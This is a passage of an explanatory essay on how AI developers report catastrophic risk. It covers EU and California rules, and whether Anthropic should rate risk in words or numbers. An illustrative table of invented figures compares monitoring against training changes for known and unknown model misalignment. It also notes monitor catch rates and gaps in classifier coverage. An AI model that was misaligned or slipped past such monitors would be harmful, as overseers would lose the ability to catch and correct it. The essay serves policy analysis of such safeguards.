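The law doesn't require either company to estimate the risk numerically. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of harm, but these can be qualitative, such as "moderate". California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but not to give numerical estimates.

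The European code is stricter about what counts as acceptable. Developers must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, explain which ones they would accept, and leave a safety margin for error. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of harm. A developer can therefore comply by setting a limit on test scores. Such a limit is easier to check than a limit on expected deaths, but adding a monitor or an identity check doesn't help a developer meet it, since neither changes what the model can do.

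### Should the ratings be numbers?

Anthropic has good reasons to describe the chance of a catastrophe in words rather than numbers. Its formula multiplies three factors, and if it knew each only to within a factor of ten, the result could vary a thousandfold. Publishing a single figure would suggest knowledge that the company doesn't have. The US nuclear regulator had to withdraw its support for the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk estimate for a similar reason.

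But the words hide differences that matter when choosing between safeguards. Here is Anthropic's formula with invented numbers that roughly fit its ratings, using an arbitrary unit of harm:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Unknown, in many situations | 1% | 1,000 | 40% | 4 |
| Unknown, in particular situations | 10% | 100 | 20% | 2 |

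Suppose Anthropic could make only one improvement. Better monitoring would halve the unprevented share in the first and third rows, which would remove 1.5 units of expected harm. A training change would halve the chance in the second row, which would remove 2 units, so it is the better choice. But if the chance in the second row were 0.1% instead of 1%, both of which most people would call "very low", the training change would remove only 0.2 units and monitoring would be much better.

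Describing risk in words also makes it hard to check Anthropic's broader conclusion. In February the company wrote that its continued development of AI passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because it keeps the company in a position to do useful things. Kaplan and Garrick would approve of weighing the risk against the benefits. But "low" could describe either a 1 in 100,000 or a 1 in 100 chance of a global catastrophe, and the same benefits might justify the smaller risk but not the larger one.

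Anthropic could publish more numbers without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It could report how many planted attacks its monitors catch, how long its staff take to respond, and what share of each kind of traffic its classifiers cover, which was 0% for the human feedback platforms in February.
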